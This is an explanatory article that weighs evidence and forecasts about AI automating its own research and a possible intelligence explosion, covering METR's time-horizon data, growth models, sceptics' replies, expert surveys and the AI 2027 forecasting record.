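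They say that "some tentative extrapolations" point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. These assume that METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024. Slightly slower growth would give a similar result. If a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach about 1,450 hours, or nearly nine working months, by July 2028. The horizon at 80 per cent success, starting from four hours, would reach about two months. The weak point is the assumption that success on METR's tidy tasks carries over to real projects.

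The paper then estimates how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models produce, every day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the paper treats anything from 2 million to 200 million as plausible. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on these researchers, leaving none for customers.

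To see how fast such a workforce might accelerate progress, Chan and colleagues assume full automation and leave out shortages of compute and data. With A as the quality of AI software, their model is

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much faster research goes with more labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β. Averages from three fields of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

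4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. That is surprisingly high, since the paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. A more serious problem is that r may be below 1, in which case progress would slow down. The 90 per cent range includes such values for two of the three fields.

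The paper discusses other obstacles. The supply of internet text may grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace, although AI can generate some of its own training data in fields such as mathematics and coding. Training runs can take three months or more. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

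Chan and colleagues, who wrote before METR's November report, conclude that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it. They want companies to report on automation to governments and outside auditors, and governments to develop ways to restrain an explosion and adapt to one. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that would attract investment if people believed the forecast but would also be subject to the new rules that the paper proposes.

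### Doubts about whether it is coming

In the most detailed reply to the November evidence, Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks much of this was the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending but do not settle how much AI itself contributed.

His main argument is about how agents perform at work. He calculates that they succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one.

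A 33-fold gap would delay automation by only about 20 months if agents improved as quickly at real work as on benchmarks, because it is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on his further claim that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. But a four-month doubling time predicts only one doubling over that period, so this is a short test. A year of similar results would be much stronger evidence.

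Other sceptics doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has a commercial interest too, having left Meta to found a company pursuing a different approach. Gary Marcus disputed in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Even if both are right about human-level intelligence, an explosion could still begin, provided AI became good enough at AI research in particular.

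The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations take time to adopt new technology and change how they work. This is a strong argument against a rapid takeoff in AI's impact, but a weaker one against rapid progress inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research before releasing it.

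The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expected date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

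That is fairly close to the AI that Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, so different definitions can't explain most of the roughly two-decade gap. The panel answered six months before METR's report. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

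For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Of those 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Naming a risk does not imply expecting it, however, and in 16 interviews participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven raised limits on compute and five raised limits on data.

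Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and they often expected deciding to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI can easily generate many ideas and that the difficulty would lie in picking out the good ones.

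Both sides also offered explanations for the disagreement. One company researcher said that colleagues had repeatedly seen predictions of AI's limits fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that people who discuss an explosion risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate for their investors. Some company researchers admitted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies.

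The numbers don't measure how common these views are among AI researchers, because Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They recruited ten participants through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. The interviews also predate most of the evidence people now argue about.

### Where the views part

Whether a doubled pace compounds matters less for when AI takes over research than for what happens next. On Lifland and colleagues' simplest method, even a steady pace would produce a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. An explosion would then require each generation to speed up the next. Chan and colleagues think the evidence favors this, while Naam thinks today's feedback loop is several times too weak. METR's single estimate of the change in pace isn't enough to tell who is right.

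**Whether experiments and compute set the limit.** Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles a company's research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI's direct help accounts for 46 per cent of the gain. By similar reasoning, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 per cent, whereas METR estimates about 80 per cent.

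METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Someone could still credit AI with part of the extra chips' effect, since the chips would have been less useful without it. But a loop that depends on buying chips can go only as fast as the company can pay for them and get them delivered. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result supports rules that restrict research compute.

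**Whether benchmark gains carry over to research.** People can agree that benchmark scores will rise quickly and still expect very different things from AI, because some think the scores are a poor measure of how close it is to human ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of Mechanize, an AI start-up. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google support those who doubt benchmarks. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how much faster AI is improving at choosing which research to do.

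**How far to trust company evidence.** Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to warn that AI may soon double the company's pace of progress while withholding the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves, which would make company claims even harder to check.

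Outside tests can sometimes make up for weak company evidence. In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research despite the weak case for it, because METR's own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Outsiders have no comparable way to check the redacted evidence for the November estimate.

### Forecasting records

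The AI Futures Project has the most detailed forecasting record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, AI would go from fully automated coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the figure for the pace of progress to 70 to 90 per cent.

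So the scenario was too fast, but it was much closer than most people would have guessed in 2025. The group graded its own predictions, which calls for some caution, though many were specific enough for others to check. In November the group calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Its members also revise their dates often. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Updating a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but changes this large within a year suggest that the new dates could easily move again.

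Other forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. An Epoch AI analysis found that forecasters had overestimated some of the progress in 2025, though its author did not think this should change their views much. In 2026, Greenblatt and METR's own staff expected less acceleration at Anthropic than METR later found. Naam's best-known successes are in energy rather than AI, and the economics blogger Noah Smith credits him with foreseeing the rise of solar power and batteries. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

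Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6 per cent chance. According to CNA, METR found with only months left that Anthropic's AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training on its own.
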